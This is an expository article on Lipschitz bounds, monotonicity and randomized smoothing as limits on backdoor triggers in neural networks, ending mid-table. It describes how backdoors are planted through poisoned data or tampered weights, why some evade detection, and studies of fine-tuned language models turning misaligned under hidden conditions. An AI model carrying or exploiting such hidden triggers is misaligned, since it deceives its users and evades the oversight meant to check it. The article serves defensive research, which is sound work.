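# Lipschitz bounds, monotonicity and randomized smoothing as limits on hidden triggers in neural networks

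## Hidden triggers and limits on how fast an output can change

A hidden trigger is a feature of an input that makes a trained model switch to behaviour it shows nowhere else. The model is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values (its weights) that a training program sets using examples. The mechanism inside the network that responds to the trigger is a backdoor, and whoever put it there is the planter. Because a training program, not a programmer, produces the network's rule, nobody can simply read the rule to see whether it contains a backdoor. Testing is of limited help because a network with a backdoor behaves normally on nearly every input a tester would try.

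Some defences limit how a network's output can depend on its input, without trying to find the backdoor. They limit how fast the output can change, in which direction it can change, or how much it can differ from the outputs for slightly noisy copies of the same input. If no small change to the input can change the output much, then no small change can act as a trigger, whether or not anyone tried to plant one. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which changes count as small.

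### The loan example

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a backdoor that always grants the loan if the customer alters a few bits of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The firm can then sell these alterations to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's test misses the backdoor because applications with the right digits are so rare that a random sample is unlikely to contain one.

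Their formal definition has two procedures. One trains the classifier and also produces a secret key. The other takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ on which the classifier gives the opposite answer, subject to the condition

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of an input change, and γ is the largest change the planter allows. "Slightly altered" is defined only when both the norm and γ are specified.

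Three norms come up often. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each entry. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry, and ℓ0 is the number of entries that changed (not strictly a norm, but usually treated as one). A customer who adds $137 to the requested amount makes a change of 137 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and 1 in ℓ0. If the customer added a million dollars instead, the change in ℓ0 would still be 1.

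A network can be fragile even if nobody has planted a backdoor in it. Researchers have known for over a decade about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make an honestly trained network err. Anyone who searches well enough can exploit these, whereas a planted backdoor may be usable only by someone who holds the key. A limit on how fast the output can change restricts both in the same way, and most methods for imposing one come from work on adversarial examples.

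### How triggers get in

A planter can insert a backdoor without touching the model by poisoning its training data, which means altering part of the data so that the trained model misbehaves. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that developers harvest data from anonymous web pages, so an outsider can post corrupted material and wait for a harvesting program to collect it. Some poisoning does harm without a trigger, as when a spammer's messages teach a filter to block legitimate mail, but to use a backdoor the planter must later present the trigger. In the classic example, described in *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the planter stamps a black square in the corner of some training images and relabels them all as the digit 0. The trained network reads clean images correctly but reads any image with the square as 0.

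The firm in the loan example has far more power because it runs the training and can write the weights directly. It can give any existing model a backdoor that only the holder of a cryptographic signing key can use. For certain learning algorithms, it can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the initial random numbers, while running the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can detect this tampering, even with access to all the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no test can detect, however much computing power it uses.

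Poisoned labels cannot hide a trigger that well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that if the trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, training has learned the condition from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, can learn it the same way. Experiments on four language models supported this. However, this requires examples of the trigger at work, which a defender usually doesn't have before an incident.

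Conditional behaviour can also arise without anyone intending it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o further on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and computer code with security holes. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to under 0.4% of standard test questions. When the instructions asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. The researchers chose the bad data, but they did not choose the format as a trigger; the model learned it from the context in which the bad data appeared. In another experiment, a model trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, misbehaved in 8.7% of answers when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but not when the user was bored on a road trip.

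Hidden triggers can also arise without deliberately bad data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports unintended conditional behaviours in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, and traces similar failures in an open model to accidental correlations in its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on backdoors, calls such weaknesses "natural Trojans" when they come from biased sampling. Fishing is also a semantic trigger, which is defined by what the input depicts or says rather than by a fixed pattern of pixels or characters.

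### Limits on the model and limits on the training

A limit on the finished model constrains only how its outputs depend on its inputs. As long as the limit holds, it therefore covers triggers from any source, including poisoning, a dishonest trainer and accidents of ordinary training. If the trainer may be dishonest, the bank cannot take the firm's word that the limit holds, so it must either check the limit or impose one itself. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the bank can impose a limit by averaging the supplied model's outputs over noisy inputs, which requires no assumptions about the model. This protects only against triggers that are small compared with the noise, and a planter who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

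A limit on the training process instead bounds how far the trained model's answers can shift when someone alters a given number of training examples. This protects only against poisoning. The user must run the training, so the bound doesn't protect against a firm that returns doctored weights. It also doesn't help in the Python-string case, where the developer's own unaltered data taught the unwanted condition. However, the bound holds regardless of the trigger's size. If no alteration of ten examples could have changed the answer to a given input, then someone who altered ten did not change it, whether the trigger in that input is a single pixel or an entire topic.

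The limits a user can apply depend on how much of the process they control. In the scenarios Li and colleagues describe, a user who gets only a dataset from a third party still runs the training, so they can use either kind of limit. A user who sends a clean dataset to an outside platform does not control the training but can modify the returned model. A user who can only query another company's model cannot change its weights, but can add noise to the queries and take a vote among the outputs.

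### Three limits on a finished model

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. For a smooth function this is the steepest slope anywhere. The constant depends on the norm, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, make explicit by defining it for each choice of norms separately. The sum of 10,000 pixel values, for example, has Lipschitz constant 100 in ℓ2 and 10,000 in ℓ∞. Designers can give a network a small L by limiting how much each of its layers can stretch a change.

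A function is monotone in one of its inputs if it never falls (or never rises) when that input increases and the others stay the same. A bank might require that the loan score never rise with the requested amount. If the model refuses a customer at $30,000, it will then also refuse $30,137 and every other larger amount. It may approve a smaller amount, but if it approves $29,137, it also approves every amount below that, so a secret pattern of digits in the amount cannot work as a trigger. Monotonicity limits the direction in which the output can change but not the size of the change.

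Randomized smoothing runs a model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the average or majority answer. A trigger that works only at one exact setting of the input's digits has little effect on the result, because the noise changes those digits. The average changes gradually with the input even if the underlying model's output jumps sharply. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show in *Lipschitz Thinking* that smoothing is another form of Lipschitz bound, with a constant that depends only on the amount of noise. Smoothing requires many runs of the model per answer, and its guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

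### From margin to distance

Suppose a model computes a score f(x), approves when the score is positive and refuses when it is negative. The margin m is how far the score lies from zero, the point at which the answer changes. Take an input x with f(x) = m > 0 and any altered input x′ with f(x′) ≤ 0. The score has dropped by at least m. If f is L-Lipschitz, the drop is also at most L · ‖x − x′‖. So m ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖, and therefore

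‖x − x′‖ ≥ m/L.

No change smaller than m/L can switch the answer. The same argument works for a refusal with the signs reversed.

Here is a loan score with two inputs, income i and requested amount a, both in thousands of dollars:

f(i, a) = 0.3i − 0.4a + 1.

For a linear function, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the Euclidean length of its coefficient vector, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. A customer with an income of 30 who asks for 30 scores 9 − 12 + 1 = −2, and the bank refuses. The margin is 2, so the inputs must change by at least 2/0.5 = 4, or $4,000, to switch the answer. The bound is exact here, because raising the income by $2,400 and lowering the request by $3,200 is a change of length 4 that brings the score to zero.

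Suppose the firm plants a backdoor that approves any request ending in 137, and the same customer asks for $30,137. The input moves by 0.137 and the score rises from −2 to above zero, so the Lipschitz constant must be more than 2/0.137, about 14.6. A bank that knows the constant is 0.5 can rule out this backdoor without knowing which digits trigger it. This is useful because a defender does not normally know which trigger a planter used, or whether there is one, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) assumes in its account of the threat.

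A second customer with the same income asks for $25,500 and scores −0.2, so the protected distance is only $400. Asking for $500 less brings this customer to the threshold, which is innocent because the score was already close to it. But someone planting a trigger could also hide a switch just beyond $400 while respecting the limit of 0.5, and the inequality can't be used to distinguish the two cases. The protection varies from input to input and is weakest for scores closest to the threshold.

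If the planter wants a confident approval, with a score m′ above zero, the trigger must raise the score by m + m′ and therefore move the input by at least (m + m′)/L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds on a bound of this kind to flag suspicious inputs.

With more than two classes, the model computes a score for each class and picks the highest, and the margin m is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. A change in the input can lower the highest score and raise the second highest at the same time, so in ℓ2 the protected distance shrinks to m/(√2 · L), where L is now a Lipschitz bound on the whole vector of scores. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) was an early paper to use this relation to get guarantees for large networks.

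A large margin alone does not guarantee that a prediction will survive a small change to the input, because the margin can shrink quickly. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary image network around one small photograph. It falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. On the same image, the prediction of a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 is guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24.

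A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit alters the model's answer. The certified radius is the size of change up to which the proof holds. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model answers correctly and with a certificate at a stated limit. Correctness must be checked separately because a certificate shows only that the answer is stable, and a wrong answer can have a valid certificate. The certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, so a small radius is not evidence of a backdoor.

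### Choosing the changes and the distance

Before doing any of this arithmetic, the user has to make two choices that the mathematics does not determine: which input changes must never switch the behaviour, and which distance measure makes those changes small.

For the bank, the answer may be "any change of less than $1,000 in the requested amount", and measuring distance in dollars works well. But suppose the model receives the amount as a string of binary digits, and the bank measures distance by how many digits differ. Changing the last digit then counts the same as changing the first, although the last is worth a dollar and the first perhaps half the loan. A limit tight enough to block the hidden trigger would also stop the model from responding to a real difference in the amount.

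The black square in the corner of an image changes few pixels but may change each of them completely, so it can be small in ℓ0 and as large as possible in ℓ∞. The fishing trigger fits such measures of distance less well. Brau and colleagues mention certificates for text that count edits, and a single edit turns "road trip" into "fishing trip". But a user can also bring up the sea in a question that shares hardly a word with the original, so no small number of edits covers every way of mentioning it. Allowing enough edits to cover them all would force the model to give the same answer to unrelated questions.

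## Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

For the linear loan score, the Lipschitz constant was the length of the coefficient vector. A neural network has no such simple formula. Each of its layers multiplies the layer's input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation function) to the result. Computing the exact constant of an arbitrary network is intractable, but a certificate needs only an upper bound, because dividing the margin by an overestimate of the constant gives a smaller radius that is still valid.

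### From layers to a radius

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the norm in which to measure input changes. Most work on these networks uses ℓ2.
2. Bound each layer. In ℓ2, the Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. The added vector has no effect because it shifts every output equally. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1.
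3. Multiply the constants of all the layers.
4. Run the model on the input and divide the margin by the product. With more than two classes, divide by √2 as well.

The third step works because stretches compound at most multiplicatively. If one layer f has constant A and the next layer g has constant B, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ B · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ B · A · ‖x − x′‖.

Small errors in the constants also compound across layers. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier papers gave a constant of 1 for both the sigmoid and the softmax, whose exact constants are 1/4 and 1/2. Overestimating the constants keeps the certificates valid, but in a network with ten sigmoid layers it would make every certified radius about a million times too small.

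The √2 appears, as before, because two scores can change at once. If L = 1 and the highest score leads by 2, the smallest change that closes the gap lowers that score by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1. This change has size √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so the input must move at least that far. For any ℓp norm, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the radius as 2^((1−p)/p) · m/L. For ℓ∞ this is m/(2L), because both scores can change by as much as L times the distance the input moves.

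A defender usually sees only the input that arrives, which may already contain a trigger. The certificate still works because distance is symmetric. If the input that arrived has a certified radius of 1.41, the network gives the same answer for every input within 1.41 of it, including the clean original if adding the trigger changed it by less than 1.41.

### Why the product is loose

The product of the layers' spectral norms overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant unless the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of its input and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. But together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would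 give. If the bound overstates the stretch by a factor of 1.5 at each of 20 layers, the radius is too small by a factor of more than 3,000.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) describes a method that gives a tighter bound by considering all the layers jointly. It does this by solving an optimization problem called a semidefinite program. The computation needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of activations, so the method doesn't scale to large networks without further approximation.

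Most designers instead build networks for which the simple product is already accurate. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation does. If every layer's matrix is orthogonal, no layer stretches one direction more than another, which removes the mismatch between layers that can make the product inaccurate. Some designers require only that each layer's Lipschitz constant be at most 1, but in experiments their layers still end up nearly orthogonal after training.

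### Imposing the bound during training

Spectral normalization, the simplest way to limit a layer, divides the weight matrix by its spectral norm. This caps the largest stretch at 1 but also shrinks the matrix in every other direction. Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss (the quantity training minimizes) that grows as the matrix departs from orthogonality. The penalty brings the matrix close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee orthogonality, so a certificate should use the norms of the trained weights rather than assume they are 1. A third approach trains an unrestricted matrix θ and computes the layer's weights from it with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. Evaluating the formula at every training step takes a lot of computation.

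The software that computes the norms can also introduce errors. The usual algorithm, power iteration, approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early understates L and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach it from above. They also describe a formal check of certification software that found exploitable flaws in a widely cited implementation. In one demonstration, that implementation certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

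The ReLU activation function has Lipschitz constant 1, but it sets negative entries to zero, so the signal tends to shrink from layer to layer and the margins shrink with it. An activation function that sorts the entries in small groups avoids this, because sorting rearranges a vector without reducing its norm. In theory, suitable networks with this activation can approximate any single-output function that respects the Lipschitz limit. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs.

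A network with a known Lipschitz constant L can still have small margins, which give valid certificates with radii close to zero, so designers also change the training loss. One version penalizes the network unless the correct class leads by at least √2 · L · ε, where ε is the desired radius. Another subtracts a fixed offset from the correct class's score during training, so the correct class needs a larger lead. A third adds an "abstain" class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. The network then picks a real class only when the answer can be certified at radius ε.

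### What a small constant costs

If someone divides all of a network's outputs by T, its Lipschitz constant falls by the same factor. But so does the margin, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write out:

(m/T) / (√2 · L/T) = m / (√2 · L).

Dividing a network's outputs by a large number reduces its Lipschitz constant and its margins by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. A seller can therefore give a fragile network a Lipschitz constant of 1 without making it more robust, and a buyer needs to know the margins too.

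L matters during training because the usual loss depends on the scale of the scores. With two classes, a margin of 5 gives a predicted probability of 99.3%, and increasing the margin further barely reduces the loss. That margin guarantees a radius of about 3.5 if L is fixed at 1, but only about 0.028 if L is fixed at 128.

Chiron and colleagues trained otherwise similar networks with different fixed Lipschitz constants on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They report certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a change of this size could shift one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or many values by much less. They also attacked the networks with a standard set of search methods, allowing changes of up to 0.5.

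| L fixed in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy at 36/255 (%) | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| No limit | 93.0 | none | 0.3 |

Tightening the limit always lowers clean accuracy here, but it doesn't always raise certified accuracy. At L = 1 the network gets so many images wrong that it certifies fewer correct answers than at L = 4. Clean accuracy falls partly because a network with a small constant cannot follow a correct answer that changes abruptly. For example, a bank that must refuse everyone under 18 needs its score to jump sharply between two nearly identical ages, and a limit tight enough to block hidden jumps would smooth out that one too.

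The row for L = 128 shows how conservative certificates can be. Almost no image has a certificate at 0.14, yet the network still classifies about a third of the images correctly under attacks more than three times as large. This accuracy under attack is some reassurance about ordinary adversarial examples, but it is much weaker evidence against planted triggers, because an attack program may miss a trigger if it lacks the planter's key.

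The LiST method automatically adjusts L until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this gives an L of about 35, with a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 34.5%. Adding an offset to the loss raises the certified accuracy to 63.1% but lowers the clean accuracy to 76.9%. A user who wants to exclude triggers has no particular reason to stop at the setting without the offset.

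### LipNeXt

For years these methods worked only on small networks, and larger networks brought little improvement. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changed two parts of the design that required a lot of computation and trained networks with 1 to 2 billion weights.

LipNeXt's first change is to how training updates an orthogonal matrix. An ordinary update would make the matrix non-orthogonal, so LipNeXt keeps only the part of the update that runs along the surface formed by all orthogonal matrices, and then multiplies the old matrix by a small rotation. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, which is slow, but large networks train in small steps, for which the first few terms of the exponential's series are enough. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The small errors accumulate, so once per pass through the data LipNeXt replaces each matrix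 with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

The second change removes convolutions, which image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels. A convolution replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that, on a single channel with edges that wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image, apart from a possible change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the channels. The shifts have no weights to train, but removing them lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves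 the rest unchanged.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, the researchers trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Data | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 72/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) | Certified at 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 | – |
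| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 plus generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 1 billion | 40.2 | – | – | – | 21.1 |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

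With a large network and generated training images, the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has almost disappeared. The constrained network's 92.7% is about what Chiron and colleagues' unconstrained network achieved with fewer weights and no generated images. On ImageNet, the clean accuracy of 57% is far below what unconstrained networks reach. Certified accuracy there falls by 16 points between the small radius and a radius of 1, where more than three quarters of the test images lack a correct, certified answer.

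It is harder to judge how much of the progress comes from size. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2% of images, so the gain is about 8 points. At radius 36/255, the earlier BRONet certified 37.6% with 86 million weights, and 40.7% when its training included generated images. The 2-billion-weight LipNeXt, trained without generated images, beats the second figure by only half a point with 23 times as many weights. Doubling LipNeXt to 2 billion weights added about one point at either radius. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger network was more accurate on clean images but certified fewer of them at the two larger radii.

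More training data may help as much as more weights. Brau and colleagues (October 2026) cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. They also warn that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the computation. Anyone relying on its certificates should check the norms of the trained weights in higher precision.

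Once a network has a known Lipschitz constant, each certificate takes only one run of the model. This makes certificates practical for tasks where averaging over noisy copies of the input is very slow. Massena and colleagues certified networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Their method took less than a tenth of a second for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image and was about 600 times faster than noise averaging.

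Their certificate also limits how many pixels a single trigger can switch. Each pixel has its own certified radius, and the squared radii of the switched pixels can add up to at most the square of the trigger's size. If every pixel has a radius of 0.1, a trigger of size 1 can switch at most 100 pixels. Erasing a pedestrian who covers 5,000 pixels would require a trigger of size at least 7.

### Transformers

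The layer-by-layer method fails on standard transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Its attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the whole sequence, and the weights depend on products between vectors. Because the input determines both the vectors being averaged and their weights, an attention layer's sensitivity to changes in its input can grow without limit.

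For example, suppose there are two tokens, the single numbers x and a, and the first output is their average, with weights proportional to e^(x·x) and e^(x·a). At x = 0 the two weights are equal, and the output changes with x at a rate of 1/2 + a²/4. This rate is 25.5 for a = 10 and about 2,500 for a = 100, and it keeps growing with a, so no single L bounds it for every a.

A finite constant does exist if the inputs stay within a fixed distance of zero, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains. But other parts of a transformer can also make the bound large. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard spread, can greatly magnify tiny differences when a vector's entries are almost equal. Transformers also add each layer's input to its output. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) gives the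 bound for such a layer as 1 + L, where L is the constant of the part that does the computing, so the bound doubles at every layer even if L is only 1.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) scaled down the products inside attention, removed layer normalization, and replaced the sum of a layer's input and output with a weighted average. In a network of N layers, the input gets weight (N − 1)/N and the output gets 1/N, so the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the output does. They also capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

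They then trained transformers with 145 million weights to predict the next token of internet text. With a cap of 1 on each matrix, the whole model had a Lipschitz bound of 10 and predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, the researchers had to raise the cap to 16 and train on four times as much text, and the bound rose to 10^264. Even a model with 36.5% accuracy had a bound of 10^110. The trade-off was milder on a much easier task, where a model with 2 million weights, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

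A bound of 10^264 excludes no trigger. Newhouse and colleagues measure an input change by the largest change to any token's vector, and they cap the size of those vectors at 1. Replacing every word of a text therefore moves the input by at most 2, but the bound would allow the output to change by 2 × 10^264. With that bound, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of roughly 10^−263. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the only input within that radius is the original text. Even a bound of 10 would allow the output to change by up to 20, so whether it excluded a one-word trigger would depend on the margins.

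The true constant is probably far smaller than 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest intermediate value inside the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. But the batch was ordinary text, on which a model with a backdoor also behaves normally. Smaller values could help make training stable or allow arithmetic that takes less compute, but these measurements don't show how the model would respond to a phrase that isn't in the batch.

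The size of the bound also depends on the training method. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, two simple networks trained with different algorithms and weight limits reached the same 45% accuracy, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. The tradeoff between small bounds and good accuracy may therefore come partly from training methods that don't fully use the slope the bound allows.

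*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists several ways to control a transformer's Lipschitz constant, including replacing the products in attention, changing normalization, and reducing the weight on each layer's contribution. One replacement computes the attention weights from distances between vectors, but its bound gets worse as the text gets longer. The edit-counting certificates mentioned earlier also work layer by layer, and counting edits suits language better than measuring distances between token vectors. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks, and they consider Lipschitz limits on transformers more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

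## Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of the input

Layer-by-layer bounds are useful only for networks designed to keep those bounds small. Randomized smoothing gives a bound using only a finished model's outputs, so it works on any model the user can run, including a transformer or a model with a backdoor.

To smooth the loan model, the bank first clips the model's output to between −1 (refuse) and 1 (approve). It then makes many copies of each application, adds noise to each copy from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and averages the clipped outputs.

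Suppose σ is $1,000 for the requested amount, and the firm's backdoor approves any request ending in 137. A customer whom the model would otherwise refuse asks for $30,137. Only about one noisy copy in a thousand ends in 137, so the average rises from −1 to about −0.998, and the bank still refuses. Without the clipping, the planter could make the model output a million on those rare copies and raise the average far above zero.

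### Why the average changes slowly

Let h be the model and h̃(x) the average of h(x + t) over the noise t. The noisy copies of an input x form a cloud around x, and those of another input y form an identical cloud around y. Both averages use the same function h with different weights:

h̃(x) − h̃(y) = ∫ h(s) · [φ(s − x) − φ(s − y)] ds,

where φ is the density of the noise. Since h stays between −1 and 1, the difference is at most ∫ |φ(s − x) − φ(s − y)| ds. This integral is twice the total variation distance between the clouds, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one region.

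For two Gaussian clouds, the region with the largest gap is everything on x's side of the midpoint between x and y. Let r = ‖x − y‖ be the ℓ2 distance, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The cloud around x has probability Φ(r/2σ) on that side, and the cloud around y has 1 − Φ(r/2σ). Therefore

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ 2 · [2Φ(r/2σ) − 1] ≤ (√(2/π)/σ) · r.

The last step holds because the bell curve is nowhere higher than 1/√(2π), so Φ(z) exceeds 1/2 by at most z/√(2π).

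The smoothed model thus has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.8/σ, and the derivation depends only on h's range. Smoothing a model that jumps from −1 to 1 at a single threshold produces this slope, so no smaller constant works for every model. In the loan example, adding $137 moves the input by 0.137σ, so it can raise an average of −1 to at most −0.89, whatever trigger the firm has built in.

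### What smoothing does to accuracy

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both the slope and the accuracy of the smoothed model. Let f* be the true function that the model is supposed to approximate, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of f*, not of the model. Inputs have d entries and are spread uniformly over some region, and a model's error is its average absolute difference from f*. Then

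|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖,

error(h̃) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√d.

The constant e√2 is about 3.84, nearly five times the 0.80 derived above. The printed proof of the slope bound drops a cross term when it expands a squared length, and one intermediate step would imply that h̃ is constant. The stated bound still holds because it is weaker than the total-variation bound.

The second inequality holds because the noise has an average length of at most σ√d, and moving an input that far changes f* by at most Lσ√d. The factor of 2 allows for points near the edge of the region. The proof sets h and f* to zero outside the region, so strictly it requires f* to fall to zero at the edge.

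In the researchers' example, the model has error ε, the true function has L = d^(−3/4), and the noise has width σ = εd^(1/4). Smoothing then at most triples the error. For a small colour image with d = 3,072 and a model with ε = 0.05, σ is about 0.37 and the smoothed model's error is at most 0.15. Changing the output by 1/4 requires moving the input by at least 0.024 according to the theorem, or 0.12 with the sharper constant. For binary inputs, the researchers say the number of flipped entries the method protects against grows with √d. But flipping one entry from 0 to 1 moves the input by 1, so at d = 3,072 neither distance covers a single flip.

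The assumption about L is also very restrictive. With pixel values from 0 to 1, no two of these images are more than √3,072 ≈ 55 apart, so a true function with L = d^(−3/4) ≈ 0.0024 varies by at most 0.13 over all possible images. A true function that ranges from −1 to 1 must have an L of at least 2/√d, which makes the added-error term at least 4σ. At σ = 0.37 that is about 1.5, and the largest possible error is 2. The accuracy half therefore guarantees little for realistic tasks. But the slope half holds without assumptions about f* or the data, so a user can smooth an untrusted model first and then measure its accuracy on test data, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out.

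### The certified radius of a majority vote

For a model that picks a class, the user can take a vote among the noisy copies. Let p_A be the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the most common answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the majority answer stays the same for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

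R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 1.16.

The proof for two classes looks for the worst possible model. Suppose a user knows only p_A, and an attacker moves the input by δ. The model that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all of its other answers on the far side. Under that model, the most common answer's share after the move is

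Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because this worst-case model is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, since Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

The straight-line bound gives a smaller radius for the same vote. If 99% of the copies get the output 1 and the rest get −1, the average is 0.98, and dividing by the steepest possible slope, 0.8/0.5, gives a radius of 0.61. This radius is smaller because the calculation uses that slope over the whole distance, although a Gaussian average must flatten as it approaches 1.

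### The number of runs

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so the user has to estimate them. Cohen and colleagues run the model on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that answer appears. From the count they calculate a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, which they set at 0.001. They subtract this bound from 1 to get an upper bound on p_B. If the lower bound on p_A is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains.

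Even if all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table shows this limit for α = 0.001 and how often Cohen and colleagues' procedure for predicting without a certificate abstained on ImageNet photographs at σ = 0.25.

| Runs per input | Largest possible radius | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 12 |
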